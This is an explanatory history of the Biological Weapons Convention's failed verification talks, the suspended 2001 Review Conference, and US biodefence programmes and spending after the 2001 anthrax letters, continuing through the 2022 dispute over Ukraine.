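- Australia looked for practical steps in the short term. Canada was also anxious to move on, but only if negotiators could still draw on the files and drafts of the past six years.
- India compared a binding agreement to a lifeboat and national measures to life jackets, and wanted both.

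Six of the seven states that had asked in May to set the composite text aside were now among the keenest to resume talks. China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya and Pakistan all supported the Ad Hoc Group or its mandate. Iran thought the negotiators could finish within a year, and said that dropping the results of seven years' work would be "a humiliation and an insult" to everyone involved.

These governments may have been sincere, but the American refusal also meant that they risked little by making the offer. During the conference the same six, joined by India and Sri Lanka, again proposed that buyers should be able to appeal when an exporter turned them down. Tóth had left that demand out of the composite text because Western governments would not accept it. New talks would therefore have begun with some of the old disputes.

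The letters did little to settle the argument either. If the sender was a scientist in a lawful laboratory, the laboratory security rules in Bolton's package dealt with the problem more directly than random visits would have. But Bolton spent most of his speech on hostile governments, and his national measures offered very little protection against them.

On 21 November, when eleven non-governmental groups addressed the delegates, the Federation of American Scientists said that the anthrax had come "almost certainly, from a US defense laboratory". The claim caused a stir, especially in the American delegation. The federation still thought that secret state programmes were the most likely threat, and argued that only a legally binding agreement could influence the governments Bolton had named.

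### How much the delegates agreed on

A Review Conference normally ends with a Final Declaration, in which the members review the treaty article by article and record what they have agreed. Delegates worked through a 90-page compilation of proposals in the second week. In the third week Tóth assigned the main disputes to eleven "facilitators", while Munir Akram of Pakistan chaired the committee that drafted the declaration.

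The work went well on some subjects. Iran's ambassador found consensus on monitoring and controlling disease, with eleven specific measures. France's ambassador won broad agreement to urge members to submit fuller returns in the yearly information exchange, although any new forms would have to wait for a later meeting.

Investigations were harder to agree on. The European Union wanted a body that could look into outbreaks, alleged attacks and suspicious facilities. American diplomats wanted to leave out facilities and lobbied for the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, to decide when to investigate. This was a step back from Bolton's speech, which had proposed leaving that decision to the secretary-general. Many non-aligned states, Iran above all, would accept investigations only as part of a comprehensive binding agreement.

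Export controls also divided the members. The European Union was willing to explore common principles that states would apply voluntarily, but the United States asked that even this be removed, presumably because it feared that controls would become weaker.

The Non-Aligned Movement wanted the declaration to confirm the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and call for its work to restart. The European Union preferred to express regret that the group had not finished. It proposed yearly meetings with expert groups to look for other ways to strengthen the treaty, and many delegations, including moderate non-aligned ones, liked the idea. The United States resisted the expert groups because it feared they would reopen the protocol negotiations.

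New wording was proposed on 6 December, reportedly on China's initiative. It expressed regret that members had not yet strengthened the treaty as earlier conferences had asked, and stated that this goal remained valid. Rissanen thought its moderate tone might win over both the non-aligned and the Western states. Delegates called the question of the Ad Hoc Group "Sleeping Beauty" because they understood that raising it could wreck the conference.

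Accounts differ on how close the declaration was to completion. Rissanen reports that on 6 December delegates had fully agreed on the preamble and on the text for only five of the treaty's fifteen articles. Pearson and colleagues write that by late afternoon the next day, delegates had agreed on the first eleven articles and had acceptable wording for three more, which left only Article XII, on future reviews. Tóth called the draft "95% ready".

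Rissanen's more cautious account seems closer to the truth, although delegates could have settled a good deal on the last day. She lists nine issues still open the night before, including compliance, investigations and export controls, and describes encouraging progress on compliance but no agreement. Chevrier (2002), in *Waiting for Godot or Saving The Show?*, also writes that serious disagreements remained on many sections. Tóth's figure may be a fair measure of the amount of text, but the missing 5 per cent included the hardest questions.

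Most delegations had brought up the anthrax attacks on the first day of the conference. References to the letters were still among the nine open issues on the last day, so the conference had no agreed wording about them.

### The afternoon of 7 December

Some delegates complained on the Friday morning that the Americans were reopening minor points and not answering questions. But the Americans had softened their position on compliance. They had wanted the declaration to state that violators must end their programmes, and now wanted it only to express "grave concern" that compliance was in doubt in certain cases.

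Less than two hours before the conference was due to end, the American delegation proposed new wording for Article XII without having consulted any other government. The delegation offered yearly meetings from November 2002, each of which could set up an expert group to study particular questions but not negotiate. In return, the conference would decide that "the Ad Hoc Group and its mandate are hereby terminated".

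Countries from every region protested. Two days later, Rissanen reported in *Anger After The Ambush* that EU delegates were so upset that they boycotted the meeting of the Western Group, which included the United States, and met on their own. At the Western Group meeting, America's closest allies confronted its delegation for having told them nothing.

The Americans thought this reaction unwarranted, since everyone had known their position for months. Their view had some merit, because Bolton had told reporters on the first day that his government meant to leave behind the draft and its negotiating body, which it regarded as "old thinking". The proposal also made sense as a bargain, because if the United States feared that yearly meetings would turn into new protocol talks, it had a reason to close the old negotiating body before agreeing to the meetings.

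But the earlier statements do not explain the timing. The delegation had not mentioned the Ad Hoc Group in its first written proposals, and by waiting until the last afternoon it left no time to bargain. Many delegates believed that it meant to wreck the conference. Rissanen thought it more likely that the Pentagon and the State Department had quarrelled, and that the Pentagon had let the State Department offer yearly meetings only on a condition that other governments would refuse. She based this on rumours from the last two days, so it is only a plausible guess. Both explanations could be partly right, because officials who set an unacceptable condition may not mind if the deal fails.

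The other delegations could not outvote the United States that evening. Review Conferences had always decided by consensus, but Pearson and Sims (2002), in *Return to Geneva*, point out that the conference rules had allowed votes since 1979. Before a vote on a matter of substance, the president had to wait 48 hours and keep looking for agreement. With less than two hours left, the members would have had to extend the conference into the following week to hold a vote.

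The delegates decided by consensus to adjourn the conference until 11 November 2002. Ending it without a declaration would have been a plain failure, with no agreed date for another attempt. Adjourning left the mandate untouched, kept the draft declaration available for the next session, and gave everyone a year to calm down. The United States could also accept the adjournment, since it had not withdrawn its demand.

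### The year's pause

Governments did little in public for the first few months of 2002. In April, Britain published a paper on ways to strengthen the convention and invited comments. In May, the European Union and 33 Latin American and Caribbean states declared at a summit in Madrid that a legally binding agreement was the best way to strengthen the treaty, and that they still supported the Ad Hoc Group's mandate.

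The State Department presented the suspended conference as a partial success. In a fact sheet that month, it said that the United States had raised awareness of violations and that its proposals had widespread support. It wanted a "mutually acceptable approach" in November that would build on those proposals. In August, Bolton was harsher, telling an audience in Tokyo that applying traditional arms control to biology had no benefit and did "great harm".

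On 2 September the United States told the other Western governments that it no longer wanted any meetings before the next Review Conference in 2006. It said the response to its ideas in 2001 had convinced it there were better places than the BWC to deal with the threat. It wanted the resumed conference to be very short and to decide only to meet again in 2006. If the others agreed, the American delegation would not accuse any country by name or raise the Ad Hoc Group, but it would do both if the conference were longer.

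The United States had thus withdrawn the offer of yearly meetings it had made the previous December. The Western governments all rejected the plan, and Chevrier reports that many of their foreign ministries complained to Washington.

Several countries nevertheless lowered their aims. South Africa told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October that the conference should finish quickly and leave the Ad Hoc Group and its draft out of the final documents. It wanted yearly meetings and expert groups that could agree on proposals about a limited list of subjects. India hoped for at least "modest follow up work". It regretted that the anthrax attacks had led to the rejection of joint action instead of prompting it.

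Pearson and Sims wanted the majority to be bolder and to vote if necessary. A substantive decision needed the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and of more than half of all the members taking part. With 91 countries taking part, as in 2001, that would have meant at least 46 votes in favour, and 61 if everyone voted. Pearson and Sims counted about 78 states that wanted a stronger treaty, enough to adopt a declaration and a programme of meetings even if the American delegation had walked out.

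They thought that the United States had few ways to retaliate. The treaty had no permanent organisation whose budget Washington could cut, and decisions made at meetings it did not attend would still stand. It could leave the treaty at three months' notice, but they could not see what it would gain. A stronger treaty would also be there for a later American government to rejoin.

This described the rules accurately but was less reliable as a forecast of what governments would do. The 78 states had called for a stronger treaty in general terms, which did not mean they would vote against the United States on a particular text. In August 2001, most delegations had refused to finish the protocol without the Americans, and many non-aligned states had relied on consensus to protect their own demands. Pearson and Sims expected voting to discourage other states from blocking decisions in future.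 They considered that an advantage, but any government that might later want to block a decision had reason to disagree.

### "Not a comma"

When the conference resumed on 11 November 2002, Tóth presented a draft decision that he had prepared after talks with many governments. Chevrier writes that it was widely reported that the United States insisted on no changes, not even to a comma. Tóth closed the opening meeting without debate and asked delegations to discuss the draft in private.

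Several non-aligned states opposed the proposal at first. The group of objectors kept changing, and at various times included Cuba, India, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan. Other non-aligned states had little enthusiasm for the proposal's contents but urged the objectors to accept it because they valued yearly meetings of all the members. The Western states supported Tóth in public, although several of their delegates privately wanted changes. Some also worried that the Americans would walk out if the talks dragged on. In the end, no government wanted to be blamed for a second failure.

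Delegations then argued over whether they could put their views on record. Britain's ambassador opposed statements by individual countries, perhaps to avoid reopening the previous year's quarrels. Over lunch at the Japanese mission, delegates agreed on two statements, one from the Western Group and one from the Non-Aligned Movement and other states. The conference adopted Tóth's text unanimously on 14 November, eight days ahead of schedule.

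The members would meet for one week each year from 2003 to 2005, after two weeks of preparation by experts. They would discuss five topics:

- In 2003, national laws to enforce the treaty's prohibitions, including criminal laws.
- Also in 2003, national arrangements for the security and oversight of dangerous microbes and toxins.
- In 2004, ways to improve the international response to alleged attacks and suspicious outbreaks, including how to investigate them.
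- Also in 2004, ways to detect, diagnose and fight infectious diseases.
- In 2005, codes of conduct for scientists.

The meetings would make any decisions by consensus, and the 2006 Review Conference would consider their work and decide on further action. The programme did not provide for negotiating a binding agreement.

Iran had reportedly wanted the first topic to cover the treaty's "provisions" rather than its "prohibitions", which would have let its diplomats ask what rich countries had done to share technology under Article X. The adopted topics covered bans and controls, but included the cooperation that many developing countries wanted only where it concerned disease.

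All five topics came from the American proposals of the previous November, but the programme left out Bush's proposal for procedures to deal with doubts about compliance. Although Bolton had called violations the central problem, the United States accepted three years of meetings that did not deal with them directly.

### Judgements of the result

Chevrier saw some truth in both a hopeful and a gloomy reading. The members would keep talking, they might make real progress on the five topics, and they had stopped the United States from ending the mandate or cancelling all meetings until 2006. But delegates might also spend three years arguing over words while the danger grew, like the characters in Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, who wait for someone who never comes. She warned that if the meetings failed, the blame would spread from the United States to many other countries.

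She also thought people underrated what the members had given up. Tóth's short decision replaced the whole of the long 2001 declaration, including the parts delegates had already settled. The members lost the broad agreement on the yearly information exchange and a nearly finished text on helping the victims of an attack. Every earlier Review Conference had declared the members' determination to exclude any use of biological agents as weapons. The 2002 document, the first since the anthrax letters, did not repeat that pledge.

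A month before the session, Pearson and Sims wrote that if the conference ended without a Final Declaration, the members would have failed to show a common will at a time when the world was more worried about biological weapons than ever. By that standard the conference failed, though the outcome was better than the one they had feared most, a bare agreement to meet again in 2006.

The United States got nearly everything it had asked for in 2001. The members would discuss topics the United States had proposed and negotiate nothing, which met the State Department's aim in May of building on the American proposals. In return, the United States dropped its September demand for no meetings and left the Ad Hoc Group's mandate in place. The mandate was the larger concession, because the United States had itself offered yearly meetings in December 2001.

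The two group statements show how little the members agreed on what they had adopted. The Western Group called the decision "clear and self-explanatory". The non-aligned states said its language had "many ambiguities". They said they had merely "gone along with" the decision and had kept open the option of more meaningful work later.

The Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate remained legally in force because neither the suspended session nor the resumed one cancelled or changed it. But the group had no further meeting scheduled and no place in the new programme, and Chevrier called the mandate "moribund". The members could take it up again in 2006 if they agreed to or were prepared to vote.

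## American biodefence before and after the attacks (1997–2026)

On 4 September 2001, two weeks before the first anthrax letters were postmarked, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed three secret American research projects in the New York Times. The projects had begun under President Clinton, and the Bush administration planned to expand the work. The large biodefence programme that followed the letters therefore built on earlier plans, and the dispute over how far defensive research may go had already begun.

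### Three secret projects

Each project copied something that an attacker might do:

- Clear Vision was a CIA project that began in 1997. The agency feared that someone was selling a Soviet-designed bomblet, a miniature bomb that releases germs as a mist, but its spies could not buy one. Battelle, a military contractor, tested a replica without a fuse to see how it would spread its contents, using a harmless substitute for germs.
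- Bacchus belonged to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon. Its experts assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment on open sale and ran it with harmless organisms. They wanted to know how easily a terrorist could do the same, and whether such a plant gives off signs that outsiders could detect.
- Jefferson was a Defense Intelligence Agency project to track new biological threats. In early 2001 the agency began seeking approval to reproduce an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had genetically modified, so that it could test the American vaccine against it.

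Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said at a briefing the same day that nobody in the United States had yet made the modified strain, but that the Pentagon planned to proceed after further reviews (U.S. Department of Defense, *News Briefing*, 2001). American officials had been asking Russia for a sample since about 1997 but had not received one.

Tucker pointed out in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) that the United States had left the projects out of the yearly returns it filed as confidence-building measures. He thought the omission was damaging because Washington had long presented its returns as the standard for other countries. Officials who defended the omission seemed to imply that the returns covered only the Defense Department's work. That could excuse leaving out the CIA's bomblet, but not the other two projects, which belonged to the Defense Department.

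### Were they legal?

The legal dispute was mainly about the bomblet. The first half of Article I makes an exception for germs and toxins held for peaceful purposes, but the second half bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict" and does not mention protective work. Tucker reports that a number of international lawyers therefore considered the replica illegal, whatever the CIA's purpose. They argued that a government could otherwise collect every part of a weapon and call it research.

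Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that the work was defensive and therefore permitted. The wording of the treaty article gives them some support, because its second half also refers to a purpose. But it does not specify whether that means the purpose of the Soviet engineers, who designed the original for war, or of the CIA, which had its copy built to take measurements. After the tests, a State Department official argued that the ban covered even a partial model. The agencies could not agree, and the CIA ended the project in 2000.

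Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation", according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal". He wanted such experiments done in the open, because other countries would assume the worst about a secret programme once they learned of it.

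The other two projects were easier to defend. Bacchus produced no dangerous germs, and making a small amount of modified anthrax for a vaccine test fits the first half of Article I fairly well. But Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) reported that a Russian official said making a new strain would violate the ban. The argument was awkward for Russia because its own scientists had created the strain.

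Tucker also compared the projects with American policy. A White House memorandum of December 1975 had listed the defensive work that the United States considered lawful. The list included studies of the country's vulnerability, but nothing about creating new pathogens or new ways to turn them into weapons. He concluded that the secret studies clearly went beyond this list and that nobody had told Congress about the change.

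Clarke told reporters that all the work had gone through extensive consultation and legal review. But former Clinton officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not informed the White House about its germ factory, that Clinton had never been briefed on the projects, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them against the treaty. Without such oversight, the government would have had trouble declaring its defensive work accurately to anyone else.

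### What the protocol would have revealed

Under the composite text, the first American declaration would have looked back ten years, so it would have covered all three projects if the protocol had taken effect by 2007. Battelle's laboratory in West Jefferson, Ohio, was to make the modified anthrax, and Miller and colleagues expected it to be open to inspection. It is less clear whether the Nevada plant would have counted as a declared facility, because it held no listed agent and might have had too few staff.

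Declarations could leave out national security information, so other governments might have learned that Battelle did biodefence work without learning about the bomblet. But they could have asked for clarification, and a false or evasive answer would have breached a binding agreement. The protocol would have made these projects harder to hide without forcing the United States to publish the results.

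There is fairly good evidence that secrecy influenced the July decision, but not that secrecy about these projects in particular did. The officials Miller and colleagues quoted called secrecy a significant reason. When a reporter asked Clarke about this, she answered "Absolutely not", then listed the administration's concerns about the protocol, including that it would reveal information about American biodefence. Mahley had made the same objection publicly in July.

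Her two answers are compatible if the officials who rejected the protocol were worried about biodefence secrets in general, not about Bacchus or Clear Vision in particular. Some of them may not have known about those projects. The policy review also produced more than 35 other objections, so the United States might well have rejected the protocol even if the three projects had never existed.

Foreign governments said little about the disclosures. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for other countries to pass off their own work as biodefence, and that the United States would have been the first to accuse any other country that did the same.

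### New laws on dangerous microbes

Before the letters, a 1997 federal rule required laboratories to register if they sent or received any of the most dangerous microbes and toxins, known as select agents, but not if they only kept them. Prosecutors also had difficulty charging someone who possessed anthrax unless they could prove he meant to use it as a weapon.

Congress closed the second gap with the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, which made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes could not reasonably justify. This let courts apply the treaty's test to individuals. The act also barred certain people from handling select agents, including convicted felons and most citizens of countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism.

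The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 closed the first gap. It required every laboratory that possessed select agents to register and meet security rules, and it required the FBI to screen everyone with access to them. Registration gave the government a list of the laboratories that held anthrax. During the investigation, the FBI had been compiling its own.

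However, screening checks for a criminal record or a suspicious connection, and a respected scientist may have neither. Ivins, whom the Justice Department later named as the sender, kept working with anthrax for years under the new rules. In 2012 the government added ongoing suitability checks for people who handle the most dangerous agents.

Tucker noted that tighter access rules had the side effect of making biodefence laboratories less open to outsiders at a time when he thought the United States needed to reassure other countries about what went on inside them.

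### How spending grew

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) lists spending by agency and year. The table below excludes the Defense Department to give a roughly civilian total. Its last three rows use revised figures from the Center's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008). An American fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

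| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefence ($ million) | Of which Project BioShield | Total without BioShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 593 | – | 593 |
| 2002 | 3,924 | – | 3,924 |
| 2003 | 4,551 | – | 4,551 |
| 2004 | 5,960 | 885 | 5,075 |
| 2005 (peak) | 8,174 | 2,469 | 5,705 |
| 2006 | 5,043 | – | 5,043 |
| 2007 | 4,781 | – | 4,781 |
| 2008 (estimate) | 4,782 | – | 4,782 |
| 2009 (request) | 7,250 | 2,175 | 5,075 |

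The 2001 figure is too high to use as a baseline because it includes $175 million for the Postal Service. The fiscal year ended four days before doctors confirmed the first anthrax case, so this was almost certainly emergency money that officials charged to the old year. Without it, the baseline is $418 million, close to Tucker's figure of $414 million.

The peak is also misleading. Congress financed Project BioShield, a ten-year fund for buying medicines, in three large instalments. The 2005 figure counts one whole instalment, though the government spent it over several years. Without BioShield and the postal money, spending grew about twelvefold between 2001 and 2005. Tucker's better-known figure of more than eighteenfold includes the instalment.

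Most of the rise came within a year of the letters, and it lasted. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts spending at between about $5.6 billion and $5.9 billion a year from 2010 to 2013, and at $72 billion in total from 2001 to 2013. These figures use a somewhat different definition, which includes civilian projects at the Defense Department.

Much of this money had other uses as well. Of the $78.8 billion that they counted, including the request for 2014, only $13.9 billion went to programmes solely for biodefence. The rest paid for things such as hospital preparedness and basic research on infectious disease. The full total therefore overstates the price of preparing for biological attack, but the smaller sum leaves out programmes that Congress might never have funded without the letters.

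### What the money bought

Smallpox vaccine was an early priority because officials feared that a country or a terrorist group might have kept the virus after doctors eradicated the disease. The United States had about 15 million doses in 2001 and ordered 155 million more that November, aiming to have enough for every American. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate roughly half a million health workers in advance, but only about 40,000 volunteered. The vaccine had known risks, and there were no cases of smallpox.

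Public health laboratories received part of a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation that Bush signed in January 2002. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of these laboratories, describes better equipment, more staff and round-the-clock service, but says the surge in local spending was brief.

Most of the research money went through the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Fauci (2002) reported in *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* that the president's 2003 budget included $4 billion for the infectious disease institute that Fauci directed, $1.5 billion more than the year before. NIH planned to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests and to set up regional research centres, according to Government Executive's *NIH seeks to sustain increased biological defense funding* (2002). The centres would study potential weapons and other dangerous microbes.

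BioWatch, which started in 2003, was meant to detect an attack before anyone fell ill, because treatment for anthrax works best before symptoms appear. Samplers in more than 30 cities draw air through filters, which technicians collect, usually once a day, and test for the DNA of certain microbes. Sell and Watson found that the programme cost between $78 million and $115 million a year from 2007 to 2014.

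The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Efforts to Address the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2011) describes the main difficulty, which is that a detector sensitive enough to find very small amounts of a germ tends to produce false alarms, and people stop taking frequent false alarms seriously. To use invented numbers, 600 samplers that each produce one filter a day would require 219,000 tests a year. If one test in 10,000 falsely detects a germ, officials face about 22 false alarms a year, and in a year without an attack every alarm is false. The report also describes doubts about whether the system does better than an alert doctor. A doctor found the first case in 2001, but by then nine people had symptoms.

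### How Project BioShield works

Drug companies have little reason to develop a treatment for inhalational anthrax. Hardly anyone catches the disease, so the government is the only large customer, and it might lose interest or demand a low price after a company has spent money on development. Congress tried to solve this problem with the Project BioShield Act of July 2004, which guaranteed a purchase before the product was ready.

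The Department of Homeland Security first decided that an agent posed a serious threat to the population. The Department of Health and Human Services then looked for a product that could win regulatory approval within eight years and, with the president's consent, signed a contract with a company for a set number of doses. The company received most of its money on delivery. The act also allowed doctors to use unapproved products in an emergency.

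This arrangement protected taxpayers from paying for a product that never arrived, but the company had to find money for years of trials. Large drug companies mostly stayed away. The first big contract, worth $877.5 million, went in 2004 to VaxGen, a small firm that promised 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen fell behind schedule, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006 without having received a dose.

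That same month Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to fund the costly late stages of development. It also allowed payments to companies as they reached agreed milestones, which shifted more of the risk to the government. Results then improved. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that the programme had added 11 new products to the national stockpile by the early 2010s and that another 80 were in development, but notes that people still disagreed about whether BioShield had succeeded. The number of products does not settle the question, since most have never been needed to protect anyone from an attack.

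The US government had supported a safer smallpox vaccine, Jynneos, for people who could not take the older kind. When mpox, a disease related to smallpox, spread in 2022, American clinics gave more than a million doses of the vaccine.

### More laboratories and more people with access

The new money paid for many high-containment laboratories, the special buildings needed for research on dangerous microbes. GAO counted 415 registered high-containment laboratories working with select agents in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. By about 2009, roughly 15,000 people had federal approval to handle such agents. No comparable number exists for 2001, because the government did not yet screen people for this work, but Tucker writes that NIH grants attracted thousands of academic scientists to the field.

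If the letters came from a lawful laboratory, this growth was a strange response. The Congressional Research Service, quoted in FAS (2009), said high-containment laboratories were critical to biodefence but could also raise the risk of an attack by supplying materials or training. It considered more oversight as a way to reduce that risk.

If three times as many people have access to dangerous agents, each must be only a third as likely to misuse them for the total risk to stay the same. The security rules of 2002 may have reduced the risk per person by that much, but a single known attack is too little evidence to estimate the rate of misuse reliably. The number of people with access is also a crude measure of risk, since many of them handle agents that would make poor weapons.

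Tucker thought insiders were a greater danger than burglars because they could carry a culture out of a laboratory in a small vial. In 2004 he inferred from the skill needed to prepare the powder that the anthrax sender had worked in biodefence. The National Research Council later rejected this kind of argument.

### When defence looks like offence

Tucker's broader criticism concerned "threat assessment", research in which scientists study or create possible weapons to plan defences. In April 2004 Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess new biological threats every two years. The department had recently set up the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick, where one division would study how attackers might use genetic engineering.

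Other governments cannot be sure what such a centre is for, so a cautious one will prepare for the better weapons it could make. That government may then start similar research, which makes the first country more worried and seems to justify its programme. Tucker called this the "biological security dilemma". Secrecy makes it worse, and the new knowledge can also leak. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* likewise concludes that some threat-assessment projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately causing disease.

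He also doubted that the research would help much. The terrorists known in 2004 were working with standard agents and crude methods. Scientists who try to predict a weapon may imagine what they would build themselves and prepare a defence against something no enemy has thought of.

Officials responded to some of these concerns. Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed the Department of Homeland Security's threat-analysis office, said that the centre would not make germs more dangerous just to see what happened, and would consider such work only if reliable information suggested that someone else had already done it. His colleague Penrose Albright said that the government had to get ahead of modified germs that might resist vaccines or escape detection. Waiting for an attack before testing a vaccine would be a poor policy, and the treaty permits defensive work. On secrecy, Clarke had said in 2001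 that it was unwise to tell hostile countries what the United States could defend against.

Parker's rule was sensible, but foreigners could not confirm that the centre followed it. Tucker proposed that the United States list all its biodefence projects, including classified ones, in its yearly returns and leave out only technical details that could help an attacker. This would have given away little. When reporters asked Clarke whether the newspaper stories had harmed the three projects, she said she did not think enough detail had come out to harm them.

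The security dilemma is hard to test, because a government that expanded its own secret work in response to American projects would not announce it. The available evidence shows that these projects made other governments uneasy, but not that any government started a weapons programme because of them.

Later reviews also criticised how officials chose their priorities. Congressional Research Service analysts reported complaints that plans lacked ways to measure progress, and that the Department of Homeland Security's risk assessments took too little account of how an enemy might adapt. GAO later found that the Fort Detrick centre based its research agenda mainly on gaps identified in those assessments. If the assessments misjudged an attacker's choices, the centre could spend years studying the wrong weapons.

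Supporters and critics also disagreed about the size of the threat. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. No such biological or nuclear attack followed, which counts somewhat against the prediction, though the new defences might have deterred someone. Other scientists had called the threat exaggerated and wanted money to go to infectious disease in general.

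### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Both parties continued to support the programmes. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes 16 years of joint backing from Congress and the White House under Bush and Obama. Later counts used different definitions of biodefence, so the table has no comparable total for 2025 or 2026.

Individual budgets give a rough idea of recent spending. For fiscal year 2024, Congress provided about $1 billion for BARDA, $825 million for Project BioShield and $980 million for the national stockpile, and it largely continued those amounts in 2025. Together, these three came to nearly seven times all civilian biodefence funding in 2001, without adjusting for inflation. The Trump administration has since tried to cut some of the broader work. In May 2025 it proposed ending the federal hospital preparedness programme,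 and that August it began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million.

### How unilateral was the response?

Although the United States cooperated with other governments on biological threats, critics often call its response unilateral. That description is fair for its rejection of the protocol and for most of its spending.

Some of this cooperation began before the letters. In 2001 the Pentagon was paying for joint research on anthrax monitoring with a Russian institute at Obolensk. It later expanded such work to other countries. The 2010 to 2014 budgets that Sell and Watson examined included $1.2 billion for what the Pentagon called cooperative biological engagement. These projects let American scientists see inside some foreign laboratories, but only where the host government agreed. They were also a small part of total spending; the Center for Arms Control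 and Non-Proliferation calculated in 2007 that prevention of every kind had received less than 2 per cent of the money since 2001.

On 7 November 2001, while the letters were still causing illness, health ministers from the G7 countries and Mexico met in Ottawa with the European Commission's health commissioner and founded what became the Global Health Security Initiative. Its members share emergency plans, link their laboratories and work together on vaccines and outbreak detection, with the World Health Organization as technical adviser. This was practical help against any epidemic, but the members were mostly close allies and did not check one another for weapons.

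UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, went much further. It obliges every state, including those outside the BWC, to deny support to terrorists and other non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also make such activity a crime, secure sensitive materials and control their export. The resolution therefore made part of Bush's voluntary list of November 2001 legally binding on all states. A paper from the Acronym Institute had argued for a treaty on the subject, a Biosecurity Convention, whose rules governments would have negotiated among themselves instead of receiving them from the Council.

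These measures differed from the protocol mainly in that no outsider could check an unwilling government, which the word "unilateral" does not convey. Under Resolution 1540, states report their laws and controls to a committee of the Security Council. Its experts can study the reports, offer help and visit a country that invites them, but they cannot demand to see a laboratory. The resolution is also aimed at terrorists and smugglers, so a government with a secret weapons programme could pass every law it requires, guard its germs carefully, and report all this truthfully.

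## Attempts to return to verification (2003–December 2026)

The compromise of November 2002 provided for three years of meetings, but the pattern lasted for most of the next two decades. Experts met in the summer and governments in December, on topics that the previous Review Conference had set. Delegates described their countries' laws and practices, and the meeting reports collected suggestions that no country had to follow. A delegation that wanted a new obligation, or a way to check compliance with the old ones, had to wait for the next Review Conference, where one objection could block the proposal.

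The Sixth Review Conference in 2006 agreed on a full Final Declaration, the first since 1996, and created the Implementation Support Unit, an office in Geneva that organises the meetings and collects the yearly information returns. According to the BWC Working Group, the unit started with three full-time staff, and the members added a fourth post for 2023 to 2027. The organisation planned in the draft protocol would have had about 250 staff. The unit can help governments fill in their returns but has no authority to check the answers.

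When the members met again in 2011, the draft programme for 2012 to 2015 still followed the earlier outline "very closely" (UN Geneva, 2011). Members also continued to disagree about why so many yearly returns were missing. In August 2025 Bhutan said the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not of political will, according to CBW Events, researcher Richard Guthrie's daily reports on BWC meetings. Other delegations agreed, while several wanted to make the returns mandatory.

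### The refusal of December 2009

Barack Obama became president in January 2009, and that December his under secretary of state for arms control, Ellen Tauscher, addressed the annual meeting in Geneva. She presented a new American strategy against biological threats, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench. She also told the members that the administration would not seek to revive the protocol negotiations.

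Tauscher's main reasons were that a government could easily disguise a weapons programme as legitimate work and that biology was changing too quickly for a protocol to keep up. She concluded that a legally binding protocol would achieve neither meaningful verification nor greater security. Instead, she offered more openness about biological activities and direct talks with governments whose compliance was in doubt.

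Mahley had given the first reason in July 2001. Tauscher gave the second more prominence than Mahley had, and it is a fair criticism of rules that depend on lists of agents and types of facility. Like Mahley's arguments, it applies much less to investigations of suspect sites, which do not depend on a list. Tauscher based the refusal on what a protocol could detect, and did not repeat Mahley's warnings about biodefence and business secrets or his complaints about attempts to weaken export controls.

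### The deadlock of 2016

By the Eighth Review Conference, in November 2016, many members wanted the yearly meetings to have more time and some power to make decisions. Iran, the main objector, wanted to resume negotiations on a binding protocol and would not accept more expert discussions as a substitute. The conference agreed on little except to meet again the following year.

It left the programme of work to that meeting, which adopted one for 2018 to 2020, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The new programme again provided for discussion, not negotiation. Iran had little prospect of getting what it demanded, which the United States had refused under two presidents, and its objection delayed a modest programme that most members wanted.

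### Russia's complaints about Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had supported some of these laboratories under the cooperative programmes it expanded after 2001. The American and Ukrainian governments said the laboratories did ordinary public health work, such as watching for outbreaks.

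In 2022 Russia used both of the treaty's complaint procedures. It first called a formal consultative meeting under Article V, only the second in the treaty's history. The meeting ended on 9 September without consensus on whether the United States and Ukraine had adequately answered Russia's questions. In October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed that a commission of all 15 Council members investigate.

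When the Council voted on 2 November, Russia and China supported the proposal. The United States, Britain and France opposed it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without the three vetoes. UN disarmament officials had told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

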